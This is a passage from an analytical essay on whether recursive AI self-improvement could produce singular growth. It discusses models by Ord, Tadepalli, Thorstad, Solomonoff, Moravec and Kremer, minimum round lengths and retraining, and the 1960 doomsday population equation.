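He rejects powers above 1 because he finds it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" when matter and energy appear to be finite. This is a weak reason to prefer the double exponential, because Moravec's double exponential exceeds 10¹⁷⁴ by t = 6, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Both curves must eventually fail as models of physical growth, so the choice between them depends on which fits better before then.

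Ord thinks A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of that number. But he considers this a narrow possibility, since a little duplicated work or a shortage of ideas could push growth back below A log A. The possibility becomes much wider when he models growth as separate rounds of improvement instead of a continuous process.

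The definitions in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) fit these distinctions. A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs become its later inputs, which is arguably true of most technologies. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI can speed up AI progress without more human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. An intelligence explosion occurs only when AI capabilities reach infinity in finite time, a much narrower definition than Good's.

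If acceleration means a rising percentage growth rate, a loop with p = 0.5 meets only the definition of a feedback loop. A loop governed by A log A also meets the definition of self-sustaining acceleration, but not that of an explosion. A loop with p = 1.5 meets all three definitions.

If A goes to infinity at some date, so does log A, so a singularity is still a singularity on a logarithmic scale, whereas exponential growth becomes linear. Ord concludes that researchers looking for singular growth need not choose between a measure and its logarithm, though they would still have to choose between measures that don't go to infinity together.

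### Efficiency and capability

Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore divides AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

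Suppose AI can do 90 percent of research tasks and does them almost instantly. All the human researchers can then move to the remaining 10 percent, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many people. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, total output can rise at most tenfold. If extra work on some tasks can partly make up for less on others, the limit is higher, about 370-fold at the degree of substitution Tadepalli uses as his baseline. In both cases, making the AI more efficient cannot raise the limit, which depends on how many tasks are left for humans.

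Greater capability alone isn't enough for sustained exponential growth either. If AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same computers have to spread their work over more tasks. The number of AI researchers then stays fixed, and a fixed number cannot sustain exponential growth when ideas keep getting harder to find.

With computing power and the number of human researchers held constant, an explosion therefore requires both of these conditions:

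- Efficiency: λη > β
- Capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

When the level of technology rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only humans can do falls by μ percent. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily work on one research task can replace work on another. If η = 1, the efficiency condition is the same as λ > β in the simpler model.

Each condition has its own returns ratio, λη/β for efficiency and λμ/((1 − σ)β) for capability. The lower ratio determines whether growth eventually accelerates, so a high value for one cannot make up for a value below 1 for the other. In Tadepalli's calibration, efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck.

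The simpler model assumes that AI already does all the research. In Tadepalli's model, AI never does all of it, but growth can still explode if the human share shrinks fast enough. When research requires all its tasks in fixed proportions, cutting that share from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the limit on research output from 10 times to 100 times the human level.

Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which he considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, so his model could be too favourable to an explosion. It could also be too unfavourable, because it leaves out an explosion driven by AI that is much better than people at choosing research directions, and counts that ability only as a gain in efficiency.

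### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis depends on growth assumptions that its defenders have not adequately supported. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI could approach the human level. But he doubts that the intelligence of self-improving AI would then keep growing exponentially or hyperbolically until it was orders of magnitude greater than that of people.

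He considers most exponential growth too slow for an intelligence explosion. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad gives five reasons for scepticism:

1. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and sustained growth at these rates is an extraordinary claim.
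2. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. In the 2000s it produced less than one.
3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes can run faster but the rest cannot, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster.
4. Growth runs into physical limits, such as the energy a circuit can carry without overheating and the size of atoms.
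5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

The growth models already include the argument about ideas, as the parameter β. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for the singularity include it too. He replies that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many cycles, and that AI researchers would also face it, because the problem gets harder whoever works on it. But the number of AI researchers also compounds. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 41 percent more researcher-years than the last, but twice as many AI researchers do the work, so the doubling takes 29 percent less time.

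Growth can therefore be hyperbolic even when each doubling is harder than the last. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that automating research can offset diminishing returns. These results show that diminishing returns don't necessarily prevent an explosion, but not that an explosion is likely. The models usually hold λ and β constant over many orders of magnitude. If β rose from 0.5 to 1.5 as the easy ideas ran out, p would fall from 1.5 to 0.5, and growth that had looked hyperbolic would become quadratic. Thorstad's request for evidence that fast growth would last is therefore still reasonable.

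His example of a bottleneck gives the same tenfold limit as Tadepalli's model when humans keep a tenth of the tasks and research needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. An explosion then requires the bottleneck to keep shrinking. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Thorstad doubts that every major bottleneck would shrink this way, and the equations can't show whether he is right.

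Physical limits determine how far growth can go, whatever the value of p. Thorstad's example is world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that a 1960 model projected it would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations projected that it would level off at about 11 billion by 2100. For AI, a limit would prevent superintelligence only if it took effect below that level. A limit far above it would still end hyperbolic growth, but too late to prevent the outcome Good expected.

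The argument about computing power is stronger against claims of explosive intelligence than against claims of singular growth. Suppose a measure of intelligence gains one point each time efficiency doubles. On the p = 1.5 path in the table, both efficiency and intelligence go to infinity after 2.9 years. But about one day before that date, efficiency has grown a millionfold and intelligence has gained only 20 points. If physical limits stopped growth there, intelligence would have risen only modestly on that scale despite the explosion in efficiency.

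Thorstad invited defenders of the hypothesis to supply a measure of performance that consistently grows exponentially. One candidate since then is the evaluation organisation METR's measure of the longest tasks that an AI model can complete in 50% of attempts, with length defined as the time a skilled human takes. METR found that this length has doubled every few months, and Tadepalli uses this finding. Part of that growth came from additional computing power. Ord also warns that the measure could go to infinity if a system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, even if it lacked other abilities such as creativity.

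In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson answer recent philosophical critics of the hypothesis with evidence that strong growth assumptions are plausible for machine learning and a mathematical model of when such growth would occur. Both are the kind of support that Thorstad says is missing, although their strength depends on how well anyone can measure the returns to AI research.

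They also distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they argue is easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. This argument makes less depend on Thorstad's objections to sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth, though it doesn't rebut them. They conclude that both versions of the hypothesis continue "to demand serious attention". Thorstad could accept this and still think the strong version improbable, since an unlikely event can deserve attention if its consequences would be large enough.

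## How long each round of improvement takes

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, progress is continuous and every improvement immediately speeds up the next. In practice, improvements come in rounds, because someone has to design, build and test a better system before it can help with its successor. Even if each round brings an enormous gain, whether growth is singular can depend on how long the rounds take.

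### Solomonoff's speed argument

Suppose computer speed doubles every two years, and AI systems as capable as human researchers take over designing faster computers. After two years the AI systems run twice as fast, so they complete the next doubling in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

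Chalmers and Ord both trace this argument to Solomonoff, but his own figures were different. Solomonoff started from the cost of computing power, which halved about every four years. He assumed that the halving time would fall to two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. His model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the whole research community relative to the human community, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. The constant a is 0.173, which makes x double every four years when c is 1. Spending buys artificial researchers, who make computing cheaper, so the same spending then buys more of them.

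For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a finite date. R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy an artificial community as large as the human one. In that case, c reaches infinity in less than five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.

Solomonoff's equations describe a growing number of researchers, which Chalmers calls a "population explosion". The series 2, 1, 1/2 instead requires each researcher to think faster. More researchers shorten a round only if they can divide up the work. Faster researchers can also shorten work that must be done in sequence, but only the part that is thinking.

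### A floor of one month

Suppose no round can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The table compares the original series with one that has this floor.

| Rounds completed | Speed | Months elapsed, no floor | Months elapsed, one-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
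| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2 minutes before month 48 | 61.5 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 0.1 seconds before month 48 | 71.5 |

The two paths are identical for the first five rounds. If rounds have no minimum length, all the remaining doublings take place in the next month and a half. The thirtieth round would last about a tenth of a second, and in that time the AI systems would have to design a new processor and have it manufactured.

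With the floor, speed doubles every month from the sixth round onwards. This is ordinary exponential growth, by a factor of 4,096 a year. The floor removes the mathematical singularity, but speed still passes a billion times its starting value within six years.

### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

Chalmers calls the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion "logically independent", meaning that either could occur without the other. He assumes that greater speed alone does not make a machine more intelligent.

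The series without a floor can describe a speed explosion without an intelligence explosion. After ten doublings, the AI designers do 1,024 years of work in a year, but they may be no cleverer than when they started. Given enough time, they could have found all their designs at their original speed.

Suppose instead that each machine takes exactly a year to design a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent and runs at the same speed. Intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 years and keeps growing exponentially, even though the rounds never get shorter.

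Chalmers also combines increases in speed and intelligence. In his example, each machine needs two years of subjective time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. If this can continue without limit, infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence exceed every finite level.

Intelligence grows much more slowly than speed in this example. Two minutes before the end of the four years, speed has grown about a millionfold and intelligence only 6.7-fold. Intelligence reaches 100 times its starting value less than a millionth of a second before the end. If each round takes at least one month, intelligence reaches that level after about seven and a half years. This minimum therefore rules out infinite intelligence but delays the hundredfold gain by only about three and a half years.

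Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop the process before speed or intelligence became infinite, but he thinks it could still push both far beyond the human level.

### A speed explosion from inside and outside

Thinking faster might help a mind make better decisions, even though speed and decision quality are logically independent. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) examines this possible connection by imagining a society of software minds that live in a simulated world.

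If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the minds notice no change in their own world, but the outside world, if they can see it, appears to slow down. If their speed grows hyperbolically, they experience an infinite amount of time before a fixed date on the human calendar, and the outside world appears to stop.

People outside would see the society speed up until they could no longer follow it. For a while they could record events and replay them in slow motion, falling further behind as they did. Eventually their equipment would fail to keep up, and the activity might look like random noise, as perfectly compressed data does. In this scenario, neither the people outside nor those inside would observe an intelligence explosion, even if one took place.

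The result is different if the minds speed up but their surroundings don't. Each mind then has more time to think between observations, which should improve its decisions. But it also receives less new information per hour of thought, so extra thinking may help only up to a point. Hutter concludes that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

How much speed helps also depends on the task. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, players could easily learn a perfect strategy, and more speed would not improve their play. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no feasible computer could find it by searching every possible game, so a faster program can keep improving. Hutter thinks the real world is far richer than chess, but he leaves open whether intelligence has an upper limit there.

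Extra computing power could also create more minds instead of faster ones, leaving each individual as intelligent as before. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear tendency for larger groups to make better decisions.

Physical steps can set a minimum time for each round of improvement, however fast the mind doing the work. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, a month's wait for a factory would feel like about 83,000 years, but the round would still take at least a month.

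### Ord's theorem about rounds

Differential equations leave out such waits because they assume that every small gain starts to contribute immediately. The assumption is harmless when the rounds are short. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to go around the loop, so the volume rises in steps that are often too short to hear. In AI research, a step might take months or years.

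A difference equation treats the rounds separately:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If A_n is the level of capability after n rounds and f(A_n) is the gain in the next round, then A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n). Capability cannot become infinite in a finite number of rounds, however fast f grows, because each round adds only a finite amount. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the next five values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. In the corresponding differential equation, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity at time 1. In the difference equation, A has only reached 2 by then if each round takes one unit of time.

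To put the rounds on a calendar, Ord adds the generation time of each round, T_n. He then proves that growth is singular if and only if it meets two conditions:

- **Zeno condition:** the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite total.
- **Boundlessness condition:** the gains in capability add up to infinity.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date, however large the gains are. If the total is finite, infinitely many rounds fit before a fixed date. Capability then goes to infinity by that date unless the gains have a finite sum, in which case it stays finite.

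Two of Ord's examples show how little the size of the gains matters to whether growth is singular:

| | Enormous gains | Tiny gains |
|---|---|---|
| Length of round n | 1/n | 1/n^1.01 |
| Effect of round n | multiplies A by 2^A | adds 1/n to A |
| Total length of all rounds | infinite | about 100.6 |
| Singularity? | no | yes |

Suppose the unit of time is a year and A starts at 1. With enormous gains, A goes from 1 to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits in a little over two years. With tiny gains, A rises by only about 10 points in the first ten years and about 516 in the first century, then goes to infinity within the next seven months. By the end of the first century, the process has gone through more than 10²²⁰ rounds, which no physical process could do.

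So singular growth can be much slower than non-singular growth throughout the period that matters in practice. The theorem determines whether a curve ever reaches infinity, but not how soon it reaches a dangerous level.

Ord warns against confusing generation time with doubling time. If every round takes a month, and capability grows twofold in the first, fourfold in the second and sixteenfold in the third, the average doubling time falls from a month to half a month and then to a quarter of a month. But there are still only twelve rounds a year, so growth can't be singular. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

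*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds a related limit using a different model, in which an improvement in AI increases research productivity after a delay, τ. If R is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which progress gets harder, the effect of a small extra gain can grow at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ. With R = 2 and a six-month delay, the effect can at most double every six months. More research effort can bring growth closer to this limit, but only a shorter delay or a larger R can raise the limit.

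In the continuous models, growth that is faster than exponential avoids a singularity only in narrow cases such as A log A. If rounds have a minimum length, growth that is faster than exponential never reaches a singularity, and Ord considers this kind of growth the default. The narrow definition of an intelligence explosion in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* requires a singularity, so any minimum length rules out an intelligence explosion in that sense, even if AI progress keeps accelerating.

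### Four phases of an explosion

Ord thinks that generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. If they approach a floor and each round improves capability by a constant percentage, he expects growth to go through four phases, which he numbers from zero:

- **Phase 0:** Humans do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
- **Phase 1:** AI does more and more of the research, so rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. The curve is steeper than an exponential.
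- **Phase 2:** Rounds stop getting shorter. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
- **Phase 3:** Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

For example, suppose each round raises capability by 50 percent, and a round takes a year in phase 0 and a month in phase 2. Capability then grows 1.5-fold a year in phase 0 and about 130-fold a year in phase 2. The growth rate rises in phase 1 only because the rounds get shorter.

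The fast exponential growth in phase 2 depends on each round improving capability by a constant percentage. If each round added a fixed amount instead, capability would grow linearly once the rounds stopped getting shorter. Ord finds a constant percentage quite plausible, but his argument that generation times have a floor doesn't establish it. If good ideas become scarce quickly enough, the percentage gains could start to shrink before generation times reach that floor.

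The ceiling in phase 3 could be much lower than the highest possible intelligence. Ord mentions several limits that could set it, including the best possible silicon chip or neural network, missing training data, and flaws in the AI that started the process. So two explosions could end at different levels.

Ord doesn't think a floor would make recursive self-improvement (RSI) safe. Even the constant tenfold speedup described earlier could be dangerous. AI capabilities might outpace both safety research and society's ability to respond. Each new model could be a larger jump from the last, leaving fewer chances to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A company a few months ahead of its rivals could also gain a much larger advantage.

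### Rounds of seconds, months and decades

Generation times almost certainly have some minimum. Eth and Davidson (2025) note in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that signals take time to travel through hardware, and that software cannot improve faster than the hardware can implement the changes. But a minimum set by the speed of signals could be far below a second, so its practical importance depends on how long it is.

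Ord gives examples of rounds with very different lengths:

- **Seconds:** an AI redesigns its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools.
- **Months:** an AI improves pretraining, the long first stage of training a model.
- **Decades:** an AI helps develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique used to print the most advanced chips.

The speed at which AI can keep improving is limited by the length of the shortest round that can keep producing gains, which may be much longer than the shortest possible round. An AI that rewrites its own scaffold every few seconds might make some progress, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model inside stays the same.

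The minimum length of a round makes a large difference. At 10 percent per round, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 rounds. That is seven weeks if each round takes a day, about four years if each takes a month and 490 years if each takes a decade. Growth is exponential in all three cases, but only the last would give people centuries to adapt.

### Does retraining set the floor?

Each round of improvement may take months at a minimum, because each new model has to be trained from scratch. Eth and Davidson consider how this would affect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software while the amount of hardware stays fixed. They argue that retraining would probably delay the explosion rather than prevent it, because better algorithms can also make training faster.

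If training became 30 times more efficient, developers could use a tenfold gain to train a more powerful model and the remaining threefold gain to shorten the run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the one before, the total stays under 20 months, however many runs there are. At 75 percent, it stays under eight months. Both series meet Ord's Zeno condition.

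They also require the runs to keep getting shorter without limit. In the 90 percent case, the fortieth run takes about a day. If no run could be shorter than that, growth would stop following the singular path, but only after nearly 20 months and 40 generations of AI systems.

In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates the delay from retraining in two ways. The simpler one assumes, as a rough estimate, that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Halving the length of training takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. In a much more explosive case, where one doubling would have been enough, two are needed.

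The second estimate comes from a simulation. The table shows how many months software in the model takes to reach infinity after AI takes over all AI research.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With a first training run of 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long in the simulation, compared with 20 percent longer in the simpler calculation. Forethought attributes the difference to how long training runs are when AI research becomes fully automated. The simpler calculation assumes that developers have already shortened them as AI gradually sped up research, while in the simulation they are still long. Measured from full automation, the explosion could therefore be slower if AI takes over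 AI research suddenly than if it does so gradually.

In the simulation, new training adds to earlier training, so it does not directly test retraining from scratch, which could cause a longer delay. But the simulation also leaves out improvements that need no long training run, such as running models more efficiently or giving them better tools.

Both estimates also allow training times to shrink indefinitely, so they can't be used to find a minimum. The simpler calculation assumes that developers can divide training among enough processors at once. If they can't, halving the computation may not halve the time. Ord expects training times to reach a limit, while Eth and Davidson consider it an open question whether training time will be a bottleneck. They acknowledge that using efficiency gains to shorten training runs might leave too little of those gains to keep software progress accelerating.

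Developers may find ways to avoid full retraining. Eth and Davidson suggest shorter fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training, and direct changes to parts of existing models. They also think that a serious bottleneck would encourage researchers to look for entirely new methods. Such methods' effect on the minimum time for each round would depend on whether they could keep producing gains without a new base model, which Ord doubts scaffolds can do.

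Besides training, creating data and checking new systems also take time. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI systems above the human level would have to create better training data than people can supply, and that this would probably slow an explosion but not stop it. *What Improves, Who Drives It* says that checking new systems may require more resources over time, and that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next.

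Governments or companies could also deliberately set a minimum length for each round. Ord mentions enforced pauses at certain levels of capability as one possible restriction on RSI. If every new model had to be tested for a month before it could help build the next, no round could take less than a month, however short training became.

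## Exponential growth without self-improving machines

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is not necessary for exponential growth in general, because a bank deposit grows exponentially without it. It might still be necessary for exponential growth in technology, in which case every exponential trend in technology would be a sign that machines were improving machines. The more useful examples are therefore those in which technology grows exponentially while people do the research.

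### Moore's law before and after computers take over

Moravec's 1999 note contains two models that differ only in who does the research. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is their speed. He assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed, so V = e^W. For example, one innovation might halve the work a program has to do, another might double the calculations a chip does with the same parts, and a third might fit twice as many parts into the same space. Together, they would make computers eight times as fast.

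In the first model, a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, so dW/dt = 1. Computer speed then grows as V = e^t, which Moravec calls "a regular Moore's law". Faster computers don't speed up research in this model. The growth is exponential only because each innovation multiplies the effect of the earlier ones.

In the second model, computers do all the research, and knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V. This gives V = −1/t, where t is negative and rises towards zero, and speed becomes infinite at t = 0. Exponential growth therefore comes before machine self-improvement, which replaces it with faster growth.

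Moravec considered a third model the most realistic. In it, people keep working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more, so dW/dt = 1 + V. The table shows what happens if people working alone would double computer speed every two years.

| Time before the singularity | Share of research done by computers | Doubling time at the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.1% | 2.0 years |
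| 10 years | 3% | 1.9 years |
| 4 years | 25% | 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 50% | 1 year |
| 1 year | 71% | 7 months |
| 1 month | 97% | 3 weeks |

Ten years before the singularity, computers get faster at almost the same rate as they would if people did all the research. A chart of computer speed would look like ordinary Moore's law, and small errors in the data could easily hide the difference. Measuring the computers' share of the research directly would give a clearer warning, because that share doubles every two years from the start.

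Moravec thought that V = e^W was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker links between knowledge and speed, and the results depend on both the link and who does the research:

| Link between speed and knowledge | People do the research | Computers do the research |
|---|---|---|
| V = e^W | exponential | singular |
| V = W² | quadratic | singular |
| V = W | linear | exponential |

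Exponential growth can come from people whose innovations multiply each other or from computers whose innovations merely add up. It is impossible to tell from the curve alone which of these produced it.

### Reinvestment

An economy can also grow exponentially without new knowledge. Sandberg describes input–output models, in which each industry buys goods from other industries to run its existing plants and build new ones. If the industries reinvest everything they produce, output grows exponentially.

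A single industry shows why. Suppose that making a tonne of steel uses up 0.4 tonnes of steel, and that building the capacity to make one more tonne a year takes 6 tonnes. An industry that makes 100 tonnes a year has 60 left over, enough to build 10 tonnes of extra capacity. The next year it makes 110 tonnes and has 66 left over, enough for 11 more. Output grows 10 percent a year, even though the newest steelworks is no better than the first. If households take half of the surplus each year, output grows 5 percent a year instead.

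Machines in this economy help to make more machines, but not better ones. Copying is enough for exponential growth as long as each copy can produce as much as the original.

That condition often fails. The steelworks might run short of ore or workers, so each new steelworks adds less than the last. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) makes this objection to growth models in which capital accumulates without diminishing returns. If returns diminish even slightly, growth from reinvestment eventually fades out, and if returns increase, output goes to infinity. Exponential growth requires exactly constant returns, which makes it a knife-edge case, as it was for AI research on fixed hardware.

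### Moore's law and the supply of researchers

Unlike in Moravec's first model, the number of researchers behind Moore's law did not stay constant. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Chip companies made up for the fall in productivity per researcher by hiring more researchers.

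We can estimate how much the hiring mattered with Jones's equation, setting λ = 1. If density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it rose about 3-million-fold. An 18-fold fall in productivity over that range implies a β of about 0.19. By the same equation, if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have risen only about 1,100-fold, and by 2014 each doubling would have taken nearly eight years. On these assumptions, Moore's law was exponential because the number of researchers kept growing.

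Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in the US economy as a whole. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes their estimate that research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time to keep growth in GDP per person constant.

As in Jones's model, percentage growth slows if the number of researchers stops growing, even if the earlier trend was smooth. Anyone who extrapolates such a trend is therefore also predicting that the number of researchers will keep growing.

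Technology as a whole may not grow exponentially. The Foundation for American Innovation also cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that US productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year, rather than by the same percentage. In his data, the yearly amount changed only once in 130 years, in about 1930, after electricity had spread through industry. A single technology such as the computer chip can therefore improve exponentially for decades while productivity in the wider economy grows linearly.

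### Kremer's population model

People can also produce growth much faster than exponential. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in 1993 in which human population goes to infinity at a finite date. As Sandberg sets it out, the model has three parts:

1. Output depends on technology and the number of workers, but because of limits such as the supply of land, doubling the workers less than doubles output.
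2. Population grows until each person has just enough to live on. Better technology therefore leads to more people, and leaves each of them no richer.
3. Each person has some chance of a useful idea, and ideas build on existing technology. Twice as many people therefore double the percentage growth rate of technology.

In the simplest case, doubling technology doubles the population that the land can feed. Technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to population, and population keeps pace with technology, so the growth rate of population is also proportional to population:

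dL/dt = cL²

where L is the population and c is a constant. The growth exponent is 2, so the curve is a hyperbola. If a population of 1 million takes 10,000 years to double, the next doubling takes 5,000 years and the one after that takes 2,500.

This is the same loop as in the model where AI does research on fixed hardware, except that better farming lets the same land feed more human researchers. The mathematics requires only that better technology increases the number of researchers.

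Kremer tested the model and found that, for most of history, larger world populations did grow at faster percentage rates. His data went back about a million years, so most of the early figures are rough. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) says they come from sparse archaeological evidence and assumptions about technology, land use and population density. If researchers assume that primitive technology could support few people, their estimates will tend to show population rising with technology, whether or not it did.

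Cities provide another example of faster-than-exponential growth. Sandberg reviews a model based on the finding that larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person. A city that spends this extra output on expansion grows ever faster, and its size would reach infinity in finite time if resources never ran out. Since they do run out, the city has to innovate to avoid collapse, and the time between innovations has to keep getting shorter. The model can describe accelerating growth without AI, but it gives no reason to expect that people can always innovate in time.

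### The doomsday equation

The most famous extrapolation of a hyperbola is *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, which Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department, published in *Science* in 1960. They wrote that human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

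Their reasoning resembled Kremer's. In most species, larger numbers mean more competition for food, which slows growth. People can communicate and cooperate, so the authors supposed that a larger population might overcome the hazards of its environment more effectively and grow faster. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

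where N is the population and τ is the number of years left until doomsday. Since the power is almost 1, each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent.

The table compares the curve with what happened next, in billions of people.

| Year | Doomsday curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
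| 1985 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years, population was slightly above the curve. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, halfway to doomsday. According to TechSpot, conventional forecasts repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, and the hyperbola was more accurate. So a critic who dismissed the equation in 1960 because infinite population is impossible would have been right about 2026 but might have predicted the population in 1975 less accurately.

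In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says the equation began to fail in about 1993. The growth rate had fallen below what the curve required much earlier. In 1980 the curve required population to grow 2.1 percent a year, but actual growth had slowed to about 1.8 percent. By 1994 the curve required 3 percent, and actual growth was about 1.5 percent. The total population stayed close to the curve for so long partly because it had started above it.

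The feedback behind the curve weakened even earlier. Bradshaw (2026) finds that the link between larger populations and faster growth broke down during the 1950s, and that from 1962 the growth rate fell steadily as population rose. Some of the poorest regions, with the highest birth rates, entered this phase later than richer ones. The doomsday equation therefore appeared at almost exactly the time its main assumption stopped being true, and the data used for it could not have shown this.

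### Why population left the curve

Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) reports one biological objection that critics raised in the 1960s, that population can't double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. This is a minimum generation time, like the minimum training time for an AI model, and it rules out an infinite population. But the curve's doubling time falls to nine months only about a year and a half before doomsday, when the population would already be about 120 billion.

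Population left the curve because people had fewer children. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to do so. The second step of Kremer's model failed. Technology kept improving and food supplies kept growing, but people no longer turned the gains into larger families.

Von Foerster and his coauthors had discussed this possibility. They proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026). The population is still growing, though, because people live longer and many are young enough to have children.

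Von Foerster and his co-authors probably did not mean the forecast literally. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was tongue-in-cheek. He thinks it was meant to show that past data are a poor guide to systems that can regulate themselves. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), also connects the paper to von Foerster's interest in self-regulation, but thinks his intentions remain hard to establish. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and he consistently defended the article in *Science* as if it were serious.

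The exact day was certainly a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date was late 2026, plus or minus five and a half years, so the margin extends into 2032. The model is still wrong, because moving doomsday to 2032 and leaving the rest of the equation unchanged would give a current population of about 33 billion.

The margin was also much too narrow to reflect the full uncertainty. It assumes that a curve of this kind is correct and allows only for errors in fitting it. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a curve of the same kind, with a slightly different power and a doomsday in about 2100, also fits reasonably well. No statistical margin of this type covers the possibility that people will start to behave differently.

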